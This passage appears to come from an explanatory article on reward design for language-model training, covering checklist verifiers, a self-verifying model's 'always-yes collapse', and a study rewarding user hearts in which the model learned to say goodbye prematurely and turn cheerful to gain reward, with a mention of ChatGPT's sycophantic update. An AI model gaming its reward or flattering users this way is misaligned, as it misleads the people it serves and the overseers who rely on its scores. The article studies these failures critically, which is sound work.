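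In a rough calculation with these rates and a checklist of five requirements, a fully correct answer earns 0.87 on average and an answer that misses one requirement earns 0.76. If the verifier's errors are independent, each score varies randomly by about 0.15, slightly more than the 0.11 difference between the averages. With a single verdict, the difference is 0.14 but the random variation is about 0.5. The checklist therefore gives a much clearer signal, though training still has to average over many answers. The advantage would be smaller if errors tended to occur together, for instance because the verifier misread the whole answer.

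The researchers trained Command R7B, a small Cohere model, on 56,339 requests. Its IFEval score rose from 73.9 to 84.2 with GPT-OSS-20B as verifier and to 85.0 with the larger GPT-OSS-120B. A program that checked the constraints exactly brought it to 88.9. The checklist runs also slightly improved the model's mathematics, which wasn't in the training data.

The gain depended heavily on who wrote the checklist and who checked it. These are IFEval scores after a shorter run of 200 steps, from the same starting point of 73.9:

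| Checklist written by | Verifier: GPT-OSS-20B | Verifier: GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 75.1 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4 | 84.0 |
| Nobody (the real constraints) | 85.9 | 86.6 |

When Command R7B checked its own answers against DeepSeek-R1's checklists, training did not raise its score (73.8). Because the model and the verifier were the same network, Dash and colleagues also tried updating them together, but the score fell to 55.1 after 400 steps. The network could get more reward either by writing better answers or by approving more of them, and it learned to approve nearly everything, which the researchers call "always-yes collapse". They prevented this by training the verifier on labelled examples and penalising it for approving items in failed answers, but the score then rose only to 77.0. The 11-point gain in the paper's abstract came from the separate verifier.

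With GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, a single verdict on the whole answer worked slightly better than a checklist (85.6 versus 85.0). Checklists seem most useful when the verifier is weak.

IFEval may also make single verdicts look worse than they are. Dash and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for two science fiction books and a set closing phrase. A verifier reading the whole answer might reject *1984* as political fiction, while the program passes any two items with the right ending. The comparison counts the rejection as an error, but some readers would agree with the verifier. The experiment was precise because it used requests that a program can check, but it doesn't show how well checklists work on other requests, which are the main reason to use checklists.

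### Reactions from real users

All these designs rely on what a programmer, a rater or the writer of a judge's instructions thinks users want. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tried to learn from users directly. Meta's chatbot lets people mark an answer with a heart, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict which answers would get one.

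Only about one answer in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers used a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%, so that the model had enough of them to learn from. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week later. This correlation may not be causal, because people who already like a product probably do both.

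Training combined the heart reward with two reward models, one for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and one for safety (weight 0.3), both trained on judgements by paid annotators. Hearts had a weight of 0 in the baseline model, 0.1 in a moderate version and 0.3 in an aggressive one. None of the three rewards was a scripted success test, so the human judgement comes from two sources, hearts and paid annotators. A developer could add this design to any of the others.

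The researchers then assigned real users at random to the three models, with at least a million prompts for each:

| Model | Hearts per million answers | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | about 1,000 | | 0.72% |
| Moderate | about 1,097 (+9.7%) | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | about 1,280 (+28%) | −16% | 2.8% |

The larger increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller one is less certain because its p-value (0.034) was calculated as if every prompt were independent, but one user can send many prompts and may give hearts habitually.

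The aggressive model also learned to say goodbye as a shortcut to higher reward. People often give a heart as they leave, so answers with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely to have one. The model began to end conversations that had barely started, and sometimes said goodbye in several turns in a row. Both trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Safety scores also fell, so the paper's claim that helpfulness and safety were maintained is hard to accept for the aggressive version.

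The reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalized justified refusals. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, and the most visible change was a more cheerful tone. The increase in hearts therefore doesn't show that the chatbot became more useful. The test measured the same signal the model had trained on, much as thumbs-up ratings did before ChatGPT's sycophantic update.

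Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. This might stop the needless goodbyes, but the annotators' judgement would again limit what users can teach the model.

Users' written feedback may carry more information than a heart. A comment such as "That's 130 words" identifies a specific problem, while a missing heart could have many causes. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trained models on people's conversation histories and written feedback, and reports clear improvements for individual users. These experiments used a fixed set of past conversations, so, as with the recorded setters in the Playhouse, no user responded to the new answers during training.

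### The landlord's summary

Here are three invented answers to the contract request. Answer A is accurate and 90 words long. Answer B is also 90 words long and ends with a warm good-luck message, but it gives the contract's notice period as one month instead of two. Answer C is accurate but 130 words long.

| Design | Likely reward | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reward chosen by task | A, B and C all high | The word limit, and B's error if the reward model doesn't compare the summary with the contract |
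| Program plus judge | A: 1, B: 1, C: 0.5 | B's error, if the judge looks only for a suitable style |
| Checklist of four items | A: 1, B: 0.75, C: 0.75 | How much worse B's error is than C's extra words |
| Users' reactions | B highest | Any error the user doesn't notice before reacting |

On the checklist in this example, a summary earns equal credit for being under 100 words, suiting a landlord, stating the rent and giving the correct notice period. A false notice period therefore lowers the score by the same amount as going 30 words over the limit. Giving the notice period item more weight would fix this case, but someone would have to know in advance which mistakes matter. If that item required only a mention of a notice period, B would get full marks.

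A careful assistant might first ask what the landlord needs the summary for. The person might prefer this question to all three answers, but a checklist or judge designed to grade summaries would give it a low score, just as the Playhouse's scripted question tasks penalised clarifying questions.

### Who judged the results

Of the experiments described here, only the one with hearts measured how users reacted to the trained models, and it counted only one kind of reaction. Programs and model judges produced the stage-by-stage scores for R1 and the results from Lanchantin and colleagues and from Peng and colleagues. Dash and colleagues used only programs to score their models.

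Model judges are cheap and often agree with people on average, but they may miss the same errors as the models that supplied the training reward. If neither the judge nor the reward model checks the notice period, a model can score higher on both while its summaries become less accurate. In the contract example, a better test would be to give people the contract and enough time to read it, then ask whether they would send the summary to their landlord.
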